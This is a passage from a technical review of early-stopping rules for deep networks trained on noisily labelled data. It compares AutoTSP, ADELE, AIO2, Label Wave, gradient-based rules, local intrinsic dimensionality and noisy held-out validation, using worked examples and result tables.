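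The theoretical support for the crossing is weak. Song and colleagues prove that recall only rises and precision only falls, but they assume that the loss is convex and that the network never forgets an example it has fitted. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. Estimating ρ from losses also gets harder when the losses of correctly and wrongly labeled examples overlap. The paper's plots show a close overlap on CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise at 50% training accuracy, although the switching point still worked well there.

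### AutoTSP, step by step

Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data*, tried to find the stopping point from the training accuracy curve alone, without an estimate of ρ. Their algorithm, AutoTSP, relies on the observation that training accuracy fluctuates early in training and becomes smoother as memorisation sets in.

1. Calculate the change in training accuracy after each epoch, and put rises and falls in separate lists.
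2. Divide the run into short intervals, for example of five epochs, and add up the sizes of the rises in each interval. Do the same for the falls.
3. Standardise each series of sums by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Find the first interval in which the standardised sum of the rises is below zero, and the first in which that of the falls is. The epochs between these two points form the stop region.
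5. Within the region, look for the stretch in which training accuracy makes the largest sustained gains, and choose the stopping point there.

In the last step, if accuracy falls in an epoch, AutoTSP replaces it with the previous epoch's accuracy. It treats a gain below 0.5 as a sign that the network is mostly learning wrong labels, so it scores that gain as zero and subtracts the gain from the next one. Suppose the gains in the region are 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The scores become 0, 0.6, 1.2, 0 and 0.2. The two stretches of consecutive positive scores add up to 1.8 and 0.2, so AutoTSP picks the first. Kamabattula and colleagues have no derivation for this step and call the algorithm a heuristic.

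AutoTSP was tested with three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracies in per cent for the largest network, ResNet-110, which was trained for 200 epochs. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. The threshold rule was given the true noise rate.

| Dataset and noise | Best | AutoTSP | Threshold at 1 − ρ | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.01 | 85.01 | 83.19 | 75.00 |
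| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 75.86 | 75.86 | 70.70 | 48.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair-flip | 88.28 | 88.28 | 84.22 | 74.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair-flip | 77.78 | 76.31 | 73.57 | 56.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 58.96 | 57.33 | 56.35 | 52.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 46.65 | 46.65 | 40.00 | 27.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip | 57.99 | 56.03 | 56.43 | 53.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair-flip | 43.70 | 42.25 | 40.25 | 39.66 |

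AutoTSP picked the best checkpoint in four of the eight cases and one within 2 points of the best in the other four. The threshold also recovered most of the accuracy lost to memorisation on CIFAR-10, but usually less than AutoTSP did.

Calculations from the paper's precision and recall figures show that the threshold did worse because it stopped training too late. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the best checkpoint had a training accuracy of only 42%, having learned 80% of the correct labels and memorised 4% of the wrong ones. By the time training accuracy passed the 50% threshold, the network had learned 89% of the correct labels but memorised 15% of the wrong ones. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, the best checkpoint had a training accuracy of 32%, 18 points below the threshold. Many correct labels were evidently harder to learn than the easiest wrong ones.

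The rule may never stop a network that cannot fit its training set. ResNet-32, a smaller network, ended training on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise at a training accuracy of about 41%. It never reached the threshold, so the rule did not stop it.

### How far the AutoTSP results hold

AutoTSP did best with ResNet-110. The next table shows how many points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best checkpoint, averaged over the same eight combinations of dataset and noise.

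| Network | AutoTSP | Threshold at 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Nine-layer convolutional network | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-32 | 3.7 | 6.1 |

AutoTSP beat the threshold in 19 of the 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Two of the losses were large. For the nine-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, AutoTSP stopped too early and scored 42.1%, against 47.6% for the threshold and 52.0% for the best checkpoint. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, it scored 33.2%, below the 38.1% from not stopping at all.

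On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, ResNet-110 fitted wrong and correct labels together from the start, and even its best checkpoint predicted about 38% of the wrong labels. Some of those predictions may reflect confusion between paired classes rather than memorisation. AutoTSP chose a checkpoint that predicted about 77% of the wrong labels, yet its test accuracy was only 1.5 points below the best. When test accuracy changes so little during training, a score close to the best is weak evidence that the rule found the turning point.

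Kamabattula and colleagues also used ANIMAL-10N, which has 50,000 training images and a noise rate of about 8% because people confused similar animals when labelling them. AutoTSP found the best checkpoint for the nine-layer network. For ResNet-32, the checkpoint it chose scored 78.4%, against a best of 79.6%, while the threshold was reached only well into memorisation. This late stop fits the arithmetic above, since at ρ = 0.08 a network with 95% accuracy on the correct labels has to fit 58% of the wrong ones before it reaches the threshold.

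Despite its name (TSP stands for training stop point), AutoTSP can choose a stopping point only after the run has finished, because standardising requires the mean over all epochs. It therefore saves no training time, and the user has to keep the checkpoints or train again up to the chosen epoch.

The choice can also depend on the length of the run. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which sums are below zero, so the fourth step finds the first interval with a below-average sum. Suppose the rises add up to 40, 16, 8 and 6 percentage points in the first four five-epoch intervals. If training ends there, the average is 17.5 and the first sum below it belongs to epochs 6 to 10. If training continues for another 100 epochs with rises of 3 points per interval, the average falls to 5.4 and the first sum below it belongs to epochs 21 to 25. Falls in accuracy could move the other end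 of the stop region in a different direction, but a longer run can move the region later.

AutoTSP's settings are another weak point. Kamabattula and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold after observing training curves across datasets and networks. They consider AutoTSP fairly insensitive to the threshold, and in most cases it was, but on CIFAR-10 with 20% pair-flip noise, accuracy fell from 88.3% with a threshold of 0.5 to 84.9% with either 0.2 or 0.8. They also note that the threshold should probably grow during training, but that it is hard to work out by how much without knowing the noise rate.

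The interval lengths matter less. The main text specifies intervals of five, six and seven epochs, but the main ResNet-110 results match those that the supplement gives for three, four and five. With the longer intervals, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise was 83.7% instead of 85.0%. The exact matches with the best checkpoint therefore depend partly on the settings.

The main experiments cut the learning rate at epochs 20, 30 and 40, which could have smoothed the training accuracy curve even without memorisation, since smaller steps make accuracy jump less. But AutoTSP also came very close to the best checkpoint when ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise at a constant learning rate, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation.

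### Fitting a curve to training performance

Fitting a smooth function to the curve makes it possible to detect a slowdown while training is still under way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations*, did this for image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Their method, ADELE, measures training performance for each class by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that both the network and the given annotation assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them does. ADELE then fits

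$$f(t) = a_0\left(1-e^{-b\,t^{c}}\right)$$

to the values so far, where t is training time, a₀ is the level at which the curve flattens, and b and c control its speed and shape. It acts when the slope f′(t) has fallen by more than 90% from its value at t = 1. At that point ADELE doesn't stop training. It starts replacing annotations of that class with the network's own confident predictions.

If c = 1, the slope is proportional to exp(−bt), and it has fallen by 90% from its value at t = 1 when t = 1 + 2.3/b. The same test could serve as a stopping rule for classification. In the invented run, a curve with a₀ = 0.591, b = 1.67 and c = 1 approximates the training accuracy over the first seven epochs, and its slope has fallen by 90% at t = 2.4. The rule would therefore stop training at around epoch 3, early in the flat stretch. It doesn't use ρ, because the fitted level a₀ replaces 1 − ρ.

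The timing made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments on chest CT scans, where they distorted organ outlines to imitate human errors. They varied the required fall in slope and measured average IoU on correctly annotated test scans.

| Required fall in slope | Average test IoU |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 70% | 67.1% |
| 90% | 71.7% |
| 99% | 69.8% |

Replacing labels too early was much worse than replacing them too late, because an undertrained network replaces annotations with poor predictions. The same may not be true of ordinary early stopping, which does not change the labels.

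The model also began to memorise label noise at different times for different organs. ADELE's average IoU was 71.1% when it corrected each class at its own time and 40.7% when it corrected all classes at the same time, compared with 62.6% for a baseline without correction. A training accuracy curve for the whole dataset can hide these differences in timing, and when they occur, no single checkpoint is best for every class.

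ADELE fails when the errors follow a strong pattern. In one set of automatically generated annotations, bicycles were consistently filled in whole, so the network did not predict their correct outlines at any stage of training. The curve still slowed down, but the network had no correct outlines to preserve. The fitted function also has only one plateau, so it can't describe a second rise. If the slope has not fallen far enough before memorisation lifts the curve again, later fits will mix learning and memorisation.

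### Waiting for the second rise

In *AIO2*, Liu, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) found ADELE unstable when they trained models to find buildings in aerial images, using maps from which they had deleted between 30% and 70% of the buildings. The best slope threshold depended on the noise rate, and fluctuations in the training curve shifted the detected point. Their own method waits until training accuracy speeds up again, then goes back to an earlier point in training, rather than looking for a slowdown.

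AIO2 uses the training accuracy curve of a "teacher", a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of past weights, because the teacher's accuracy fluctuates less. After each epoch, it fits a straight line to a window of recent accuracy values. When the line's slope at one epoch is lower than at each of the next 25, AIO2 takes that epoch as the end of the curve's flat stretch. It repeats this with windows of 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs and averages the four results.

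AIO2 finds where the flat stretch began by fitting ADELE's function to the curve up to the detected end. The stretch begins at the epoch where the fitted slope drops to the average slope since the start of training, so the user doesn't have to set a threshold. Training then resumes, with label correction, from the midpoint of the stretch. For example, if accuracy rose from 0.30 at epoch 1 to 0.70 at epoch 80, the detected end, the average slope is 0.005 per epoch. If the fitted slope drops to that value at epoch 20, AIO2 goes back to epoch 50. A user can limit storage by saving only every fifth checkpoint and resuming from the one nearest the midpoint.

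Unlike AutoTSP, this procedure works without a finished run, but it needs a flat stretch long enough to measure. In the MNIST runs at 40% noise, test accuracy peaked before even AIO2's shortest window would have been full. Shorter windows or several measurements per epoch might help there, but the slopes would be noisier.

A flat curve also doesn't mean that the network has stopped fitting errors. Liu and colleagues found that when half of the buildings were missing from the maps, the network fitted wrong labels near the edges of the missing buildings from the start of training, while wrong labels in their interiors had little effect until about epoch 75. The midpoint is a compromise between these two processes, and AIO2 allows for errors at the edges of the buildings it adds by blurring those edges.

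More recent work uses signals other than training accuracy. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) uses the peak of a score on noisy held-out data to decide when to start correcting labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) compared several stopping rules, but none based on training accuracy, so their results don't show how the threshold or AutoTSP would rank. They did include a rule from Yuan and colleagues that counts how many training examples change their predicted class between epochs. Training accuracy doesn't reflect many of these changes, because it stays the same when one prediction becomes right and another becomes wrong.

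## Rules that watch the stability of predictions and other internal signals

A network's predictions on its training set become more stable as it learns the classes, then less stable when it starts to fit wrong labels. Label Wave (Yuan et al., ICLR 2024) tries to stop training when the predictions are most stable. It needs no held-out examples and no estimate of the noise rate. Other rules look for a similar turning point in the gradients or the network's internal representations, but there is less evidence that they work on noisy labels.

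### Counting prediction changes

Let ŷ_i^t be the class that the network predicts for training example i after epoch t. The number of prediction changes among n examples is

$$PC_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big]$$

If the predictions for five images go from cat, ship, dog, truck and deer to cat, ship, cat, truck and horse, the count is 2. The given labels affect the count only through training, because the formula doesn't use them.

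Because the count fluctuates, Label Wave averages the last k values:

$$PC'_t = \frac{PC_t + PC_{t-1} + \dots + PC_{t-k+1}}{k}$$

It then applies a patience counter with patience p to this average, treating lower values as better. The method requires one extra pass through the training set per epoch to collect predictions, without updating the weights.

The invented run below has 1,000 training examples, k = 3 and p = 3.

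| Epoch | Prediction changes | Three-epoch average | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 420 | – | – |
| 3 | 300 | – | – |
| 4 | 210 | 310 | 0 |
| 5 | 240 | 250 | 0 |
| 6 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| 7 | 170 | 187 | 0 |
| 8 | 250 | 190 | 1 |
| 9 | 270 | 230 | 2 |
| 10 | 300 | 273 | 3 |

Training stops after epoch 10, and the rule returns the checkpoint from epoch 7. The unsmoothed count is lowest at epoch 6, so averaging delayed the choice by one epoch. With a patience of 1 and no averaging, the small rise at epoch 5 would have ended training, and the rule would have returned the checkpoint from epoch 4, a worse choice than epoch 7.

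### Three stages of training

Yuan and colleagues divide training on noisy labels into three stages. In the first, the network learns simple patterns, and both test error and prediction changes fall. The second stage, which they call "learning confusing patterns", begins when test error reaches its minimum. The network then fits many mislabelled examples, and test error and prediction changes both rise. In the third stage, memorisation, prediction changes fall again and eventually level off, while test error stays high.

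Label Wave looks for the first minimum rather than the lowest value of the whole run because of the third stage, when a network that has memorised every label can have very stable predictions. If the counts in the invented run fell to 100 by epoch 80, the lowest average would belong to a network that had fitted most of the noise. The patience can't be set too high, because a rule that waits too long can reach this second decline. Values up to 10 caused no such problem in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 20% to 80% noise.

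Some of the rise in the second stage is unavoidable. If the network predicts the true class of a mislabelled example at the turning point, that prediction has to change at least once before the network fits the wrong label. With 40,000 training images and 40% noise, that means up to 16,000 changes. Spread evenly over 50 epochs, they would add 320 per epoch, or 0.8% of the training set.

Correctly labelled examples add many more changes, since over half of them lost their record of stable correct predictions after the turning point. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the network generalising from wrong labels. When it fits a ship labelled "truck", its outputs on similar ships also move towards "truck", and it misclassifies some of them. Training on their correct labels reverses these errors when the ships next appear in a batch, so each affected ship adds two changes.

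These round trips should become rarer once the network can fit each label without disturbing its neighbours. But Yuan and colleagues say their measurements don't satisfactorily explain the change from the second stage to the third, which they leave as an open question.

### How close Label Wave comes to the best checkpoint

The basic experiment trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and a constant learning rate of 0.01. Yuan and colleagues varied the noise, dataset, network and optimiser in about 40 further settings and ran each five times. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for some of these settings.

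| Setting | Best checkpoint | Label Wave | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric noise | 37.46 | 37.08 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent noise | 77.69 | 76.81 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels with 40% noise | 76.23 | 75.98 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network | 78.00 | 77.77 | 0.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 34.88 | 34.20 | 0.68 |
| Clothing1M, a million clothing images | 70.56 | 70.12 | 0.44 |
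| NEWS, text | 42.58 | 42.06 | 0.52 |

The gap was below one percentage point in every setting. These tests were broader than those of the training accuracy rules and included human labelling errors. But a small gap is weak evidence that a rule works if test accuracy hardly falls after its peak, as can happen with errors from web searches. The comparison doesn't give accuracy at the last epoch, so it doesn't show in which settings the choice of checkpoint mattered.

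A second comparison is between Label Wave, which uses all the training data, and validation accuracy on a noisy held-out part of that data. It uses two datasets, both with 40% symmetric noise.

| Dataset | 5% held out | 10% | 20% | 30% | Label Wave | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.29 | 79.93 | 78.94 | 77.38 | 81.61 | 81.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.69 | 48.42 | 45.96 | 43.65 | 50.96 | 51.05 |

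Yuan and colleagues repeated this with six training methods designed for noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, Label Wave beat the best held-out option for each method by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The gain was smallest with early-learning regularisation, which already limits memorisation during training, so a stopping rule has less to prevent.

### Better timing or more data

The held-out baselines use a different signal and train on fewer examples, so these tables mix two effects. The first comparison lets us roughly separate them, because its basic setup also held out 20% of the data. Label Wave scored 79.4% to 79.7% in three entries with the same basic settings, while validation accuracy with a 20% split scored 78.9%. Timing therefore accounts for about 0.4 to 0.8 points of Label Wave's 2.7-point lead over the 20% split, and training on more data accounts for the remaining 1.9 to 2.3 points.

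A fairer baseline for accuracy would be to retrain on all the data, as Prechelt advised, for the training time chosen using the validation run.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the two signals on the same subsets of 250 to 16,000 examples. They measured how closely each signal's ranking of the checkpoints matched the ranking by test accuracy. The ranking by prediction changes matched more closely, which is more direct evidence that this signal helps in choosing when to stop training.

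Prediction changes also correlated strongly with test accuracy, at −0.86 without averaging, −0.96 with k = 3 and −0.94 with k = 10. But a signal can correlate strongly with test accuracy over a run and still reach its minimum several epochs after accuracy peaks.

In two of the published results, Label Wave's average is higher than that of the "global maximum": 80.38% against 80.08% with a learning rate of 0.01, and 80.59% against 80.23% with a batch size of 64. This is impossible as described, because no checkpoint can beat the best checkpoint of its own run. The averages being compared probably come from different sets of runs. The table gives both differences as positive numbers, which makes the problem easy to miss.

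Four entries, including the one with a learning rate of 0.01, appear to describe the same basic setup. Label Wave's average ranges from 79.4% to 80.4% across them. That 1-point spread is slightly larger than the biggest gap in the whole comparison, so a single gap of 0.3 points is not a precise measurement. The consistency across dozens of settings is better evidence that Label Wave usually stops near the peak.

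### When prediction changes give no clear signal

Label Wave depends on the second stage. Yuan and colleagues say that it doesn't apply when there is little or no label noise, and that strong regularisation can also remove the rise in prediction changes. They add that stopping early may then be unnecessary, because test error often keeps falling.

Fitting is harder to detect at lower noise rates because fewer predictions have to change. With 50,000 examples and 2% noise, fitting every wrong label requires about 1,000 changes, or 20 per epoch over 50 epochs, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. At 10% noise, the rule still worked on CIFAR-10, with gaps of 0.54 points for symmetric noise and 0.35 points for instance-dependent noise.

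The rule still worked with the combinations of regularisation that Yuan and colleagues tried at 40% noise. These used dropout and mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels.

| Regularisation | Label Wave | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.79 | 67.15 |
| Batch normalisation and data augmentation | 81.61 | 81.76 |
| The same, with dropout | 83.57 | 83.77 |
| The same, with mixup | 82.38 | 83.09 |
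| The same, with dropout and mixup | 83.67 | 84.05 |

Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, and data augmentation together raised the best accuracy by almost 15 points. That is far more than any difference between good stopping rules in these experiments.

Changes in the learning rate could be a bigger problem. Smaller steps flip fewer predictions, so a scheduled cut can lower the number of flips even while the network is memorising. A cut just after the turning point could hide the rise in flips and let training continue. The basic experiment avoids this problem by keeping the learning rate constant.

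### Gradients no larger than sampling error

*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposes stopping when the training gradient no longer carries information about new data. A training set is only a sample, so its gradient differs from the gradient over all possible examples. That full gradient is zero at the weights that are best for all possible examples, so any training gradient that remains there is sampling error, and following it fits accidental features of the sample.

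Take a batch of m examples and a model with D weights. Let g_k be component k of the batch gradient, and s_k² the variance of that component across individual examples. If the true gradient is zero, g_k² averages s_k²/m. The rule stops training when

$$1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{m\,g_k^2}{s_k^2} > 0$$

This happens when the squared components are smaller on average than sampling error alone would make them. With 100 examples and a variance of 4, a component of 0.6 adds 9 to the sum and a component of 0.1 adds 0.25.

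The idea seems well suited to label noise. Once the gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples nearly cancel along the shared pattern, the average gradient is small, but individual gradients still vary widely.

However, Mahsereci and colleagues did not add wrong labels in their experiments. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, they held out 60 for validation, but the validation loss kept falling, so it never gave a stopping point. The gradient rule, which used all 200 examples for training, stopped at an acceptable point, with a lower test loss than the model trained on 140 examples ever reached. As with Label Wave, part of that advantage comes from the extra training data.

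On MNIST, the rule did as well as or better than stopping based on a validation set of 10,000 images in three runs with small batches. When each step used the whole training set, it stopped a little early, with a test loss of 0.12 compared with 0.09.

The rule requires the variance of the gradient across examples. Calculating it raises the computation in the backward pass, the step that computes gradients, to about 1.25 times the usual amount. The rule also assumes that training produces a better model before it reaches the lowest training loss. If the model never overfits, the rule still stops training early and leaves the model undertrained.

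Later methods also use gradients to decide when to stop training. *GradES* (2025) stops training individual weight matrices in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, when their gradients become small. *ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026) uses a statistical test on gradients to determine when to stop training a set of decision trees, but the test requires validation data.

### Disagreement between batches

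A step that teaches a network a shared pattern should help on other batches too, whereas a step that memorises individual labels helps mainly on its own batch. Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, measure the difference by comparing the gradients of two training batches:

$$D_{i,j} = \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert_2$$

Gradient disparity is the distance between the gradients of two batches, averaged over all pairs among five batches. It is motivated by a theoretical bound suggesting that the further apart two gradients are, the more a step on one batch may worsen performance on the other. Gradients usually shrink during training, so the method rescales the losses within each batch to make early and late values comparable. Training stops at the fifth epoch in which disparity has increased or, in another version of the rule, after five increases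 in a row.

Forouzesh and Thiran tested the first version after giving random labels to half of the training examples. They compared it with tenfold cross-validation, which trains ten networks and holds out a different tenth of the data each time. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.32% with gradient disparity and 97.28% with cross-validation, or 97.31% after retraining on all the data up to the epoch that cross-validation suggested. Gradient disparity therefore reached about the same accuracy with much less computation.

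On CIFAR-100 it scored 3.7%, compared with 1.6%, but those networks trained on only 1,280 images and random guessing would score 1%, so the result is weak evidence about networks that classify well.

A separate MNIST experiment, also with half the labels random, compared more signals. The lowest test error at any point in training was 13.8%. Stopping by gradient disparity gave an error of 16.7%, compared with 17.9% for fivefold cross-validation, 24.6% for Mahsereci and colleagues' rule, and 25.7% for training to the end. Five other signals gave errors between 29% and 38%, worse than not stopping early. Most of them were not designed as stopping rules, but the result shows that a plausible measure of gradient agreement can stop training at a very bad time.

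How a stopping rule counts increases can matter more than which signal it tracks. Forouzesh and Thiran trained models to detect abnormalities in scans of injured knees, without added label noise. Stopping at the fifth overall increase in gradient disparity gave an AUROC of 0.73, while waiting for five increases in a row gave 0.88. Using cross-validation instead of gradient disparity changed each figure by less than 0.02.

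In an outside test, *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) found both versions unusable, because the first consistently stopped too early and the second rarely stopped at all. Random fluctuations alone can produce this pattern. If they raise the signal in 30% of epochs, the fifth increase comes after about 17 epochs on average, but five in a row take almost 600. The paper also tested Label Wave and validation sets of 1% and 10%. Its own signal, which measures how well gradients align with the network's weights, matched or beat most alternatives.

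### The dimensionality of representations

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before its final layer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, track how many dimensions these representations occupy locally. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, the points lie roughly on a two-dimensional surface, and if it takes in eight times as many, they fill three dimensions.

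For an example with k nearest neighbours at distances r_1 to r_k, the largest being r_max, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

Ma and colleagues average local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) over ten batches of 128 examples, using k = 20 nearest neighbors. The calculation needs only the distances between representations and adds 1 to 2% to training time.

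On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with clean labels, dimensionality fell and then stabilised. With 40% symmetric noise, it fell and later rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues suggest that memorising a wrong label moves an example's representation into a group where it doesn't belong. For example, a cat labelled "dog" would remain an outlier among the dogs, and the representation would need extra dimensions to accommodate it.

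The rule flags the turning point when dimensionality is more than two standard deviations above its mean over a window of preceding epochs, then goes back one epoch. It works best after the curve has flattened. If the last five values are 10, 9, 8.4, 8.1 and 8.0, for example, the mean is 8.7 and the standard deviation about 0.7, so dimensionality would have to jump from 8.0 to above 10.2 to trigger the rule. The rule could therefore miss the turning point for several epochs if a network starts memorising soon after learning the classes.

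Ma and colleagues continue training past this point, using labels that mix the given label with the network's own prediction and rely more on the prediction as training goes on and dimensionality rises. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, this reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. The gain reflects both the detected turning point and the new labels, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work for stopping alone. The experiments used only symmetric noise.

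Local dimension can also fall and then rise in text models trained without deliberately added noise. *Less is More* (2025) trained a BERT language model to recognise emotions in dialogue. The average local dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 over the next eight epochs while validation loss increased strongly. A rise in dimension may therefore indicate overfitting in general, and it doesn't prove that a network is fitting wrong labels.

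Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a related change in the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions among the gradients of individual examples. The rank rose during memorisation and fell once the network had fitted the wrong labels. At the peak, 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rank were mislabelled under synthetic noise, and 94% were mislabelled with human labels on CIFAR-10. The peak comes too late to use as a stopping point, but it could help to find the wrong labels.

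## Noisy held-out labels and a comparison of the rules

Labels held out from the training data are as noisy as the rest, but they may still be good enough for early stopping. If accuracy on these labels peaks at the same epoch as accuracy on the true classes, an ordinary patience counter can detect the peak without any clean labels.

### Accuracy against partly wrong labels

Suppose that a network predicts the true class of a share A of new examples, and that the held-out labels have symmetric noise at rate ρ over C classes. A prediction matches the given label if both are right, which happens for a share (1 − ρ)A of the examples. It also matches if the network is wrong and the label happens to name the same wrong class, which has a probability of ρ/(C − 1) for each misclassified example. The expected noisy accuracy, meaning accuracy against the given labels, is therefore

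$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\rho)A + \frac{\rho}{C-1}(1-A)$$

The formula holds only if the network never trained on these examples, so it can't have memorised their labels. Each extra point of clean accuracy adds 1 − ρC/(C − 1) points of expected noisy accuracy. This amount is positive as long as ρ is below (C − 1)/C, or 90% with ten classes, so the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy also has the highest expected noisy accuracy.

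Toner and Storkey (2024) proved the same relation in terms of error rates in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. They also checked it on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise by plotting each checkpoint's clean and noisy accuracy against each other. The points lay almost exactly on the predicted straight line.

Noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between checkpoints, which makes them harder to rank. With ten classes, a one-point difference in clean accuracy becomes a difference of 0.56 points in noisy accuracy at ρ = 0.4 and 0.11 points at ρ = 0.8. The table gives the approximate chance that noisy accuracy correctly ranks two checkpoints that make the same prediction on 93% of the held-out examples. The remaining 7% consists of 4% where only the better checkpoint is right and 3% where only the worse one is, so the better one leads by one point in clean accuracy.

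| Noise rate | Noisy points per clean point | Correct ranking, 1,000 examples | Correct ranking, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 75% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 60% | 71% |

At 80% noise, comparing two checkpoints one point apart on 1,000 held-out examples picks the better one only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The wrong choice is only one point worse, and larger differences are easier to detect. But a run has many checkpoints, and with so little signal, one that is several points below the best can score highest by luck.

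### Noise that favours some wrong labels

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend the argument to asymmetric noise. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, that the true label is more common in its class than any single wrong label, and that the network could in principle represent a perfect classifier. Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, 1 − ρ. For any other classifier,

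$$1-A \;\le\; \frac{(1-\rho)-A_{\text{noisy}}}{\min_{i\neq j}\,(T_{ii}-T_{ij})}$$

where T is the transition matrix. With 40% pair-flip noise, the denominator is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A noisy accuracy of 58% then guarantees a clean accuracy of at least 90%, but a noisy accuracy of 50% guarantees only 50%. The theorem is informative about nearly perfect classifiers, whereas early stopping usually has to choose between checkpoints that are far from perfect.

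Chen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that the measured noisy accuracy overstates the true noisy accuracy by no more than 4.8 points. They consider this bound tight, but at 80% symmetric noise, a 4.8-point difference in noisy accuracy corresponds to a 43-point difference in clean accuracy. The bound applies to a single classifier fixed in advance, not to the best of a hundred checkpoints compared on the same labels.

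Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, and held out 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training examples to choose a checkpoint. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 changes 40% of the labels in five classes to a similar class, such as "deer" to "horse".

| Dataset and noise | Last epoch | Checkpoint chosen with noisy labels |
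|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.30 | 93.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 74.18 | 90.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 59.15 | 82.48 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 79.47 | 89.07 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 55.96 | 66.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair-flip | 51.11 | 54.46 |

Choosing a checkpoint with noisy held-out labels avoided most of the damage from long training on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't include the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't show how much more accurate that checkpoint was than the chosen one. The gain was smallest under pair-flip noise on CIFAR-100. In a further test of that setting without data augmentation, the chosen checkpoint scored 41.2%, slightly below the 42.3% from the last epoch.

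A noisy held-out set can also help detect failures unrelated to memorisation. With one loss function designed for noisy labels, some runs on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise collapsed. Accuracy averaged 41.6% at the last epoch, compared with 91.1% at the checkpoints chosen with noisy labels.

Chen and colleagues compared clean and noisy validation on Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors. Choosing a checkpoint with 14,000 clean labels gave 69.0% accuracy, and using 14,000 noisy labels instead gave 69.1%. However, the last epoch reached about 68%, so neither choice could make much difference.

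### How noisy accuracy can prefer the worse checkpoint

Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise with the same rate everywhere is the only kind for which noisy accuracy ranks every possible set of models correctly. Under any other noise, noisy accuracy depends on which mistakes a model makes as well as how many.

To see why, let g_j be the share of held-out examples for which the network predicts the j-th most likely given label, and let η_j be the probability of that label. If the true label is the most likely one, every prediction with j ≥ 2 is a mistake. Clean accuracy is 1 minus the sum of these g_j. When every class has the same set of error probabilities, noisy accuracy is

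$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\rho) - \sum_{j\ge 2}\,(1-\rho-\eta_j)\,g_j$$

Noisy accuracy therefore penalises a mistake less if annotators often make it too. Under 40% pair-flip noise, the penalty is 0.2 for predicting the paired class and 0.6 for predicting any other wrong class. A checkpoint with 80% clean accuracy whose errors all fall in the paired class scores 56%, while one with 90% clean accuracy whose errors all fall in other wrong classes scores 54%, so the rule would choose the less accurate checkpoint.

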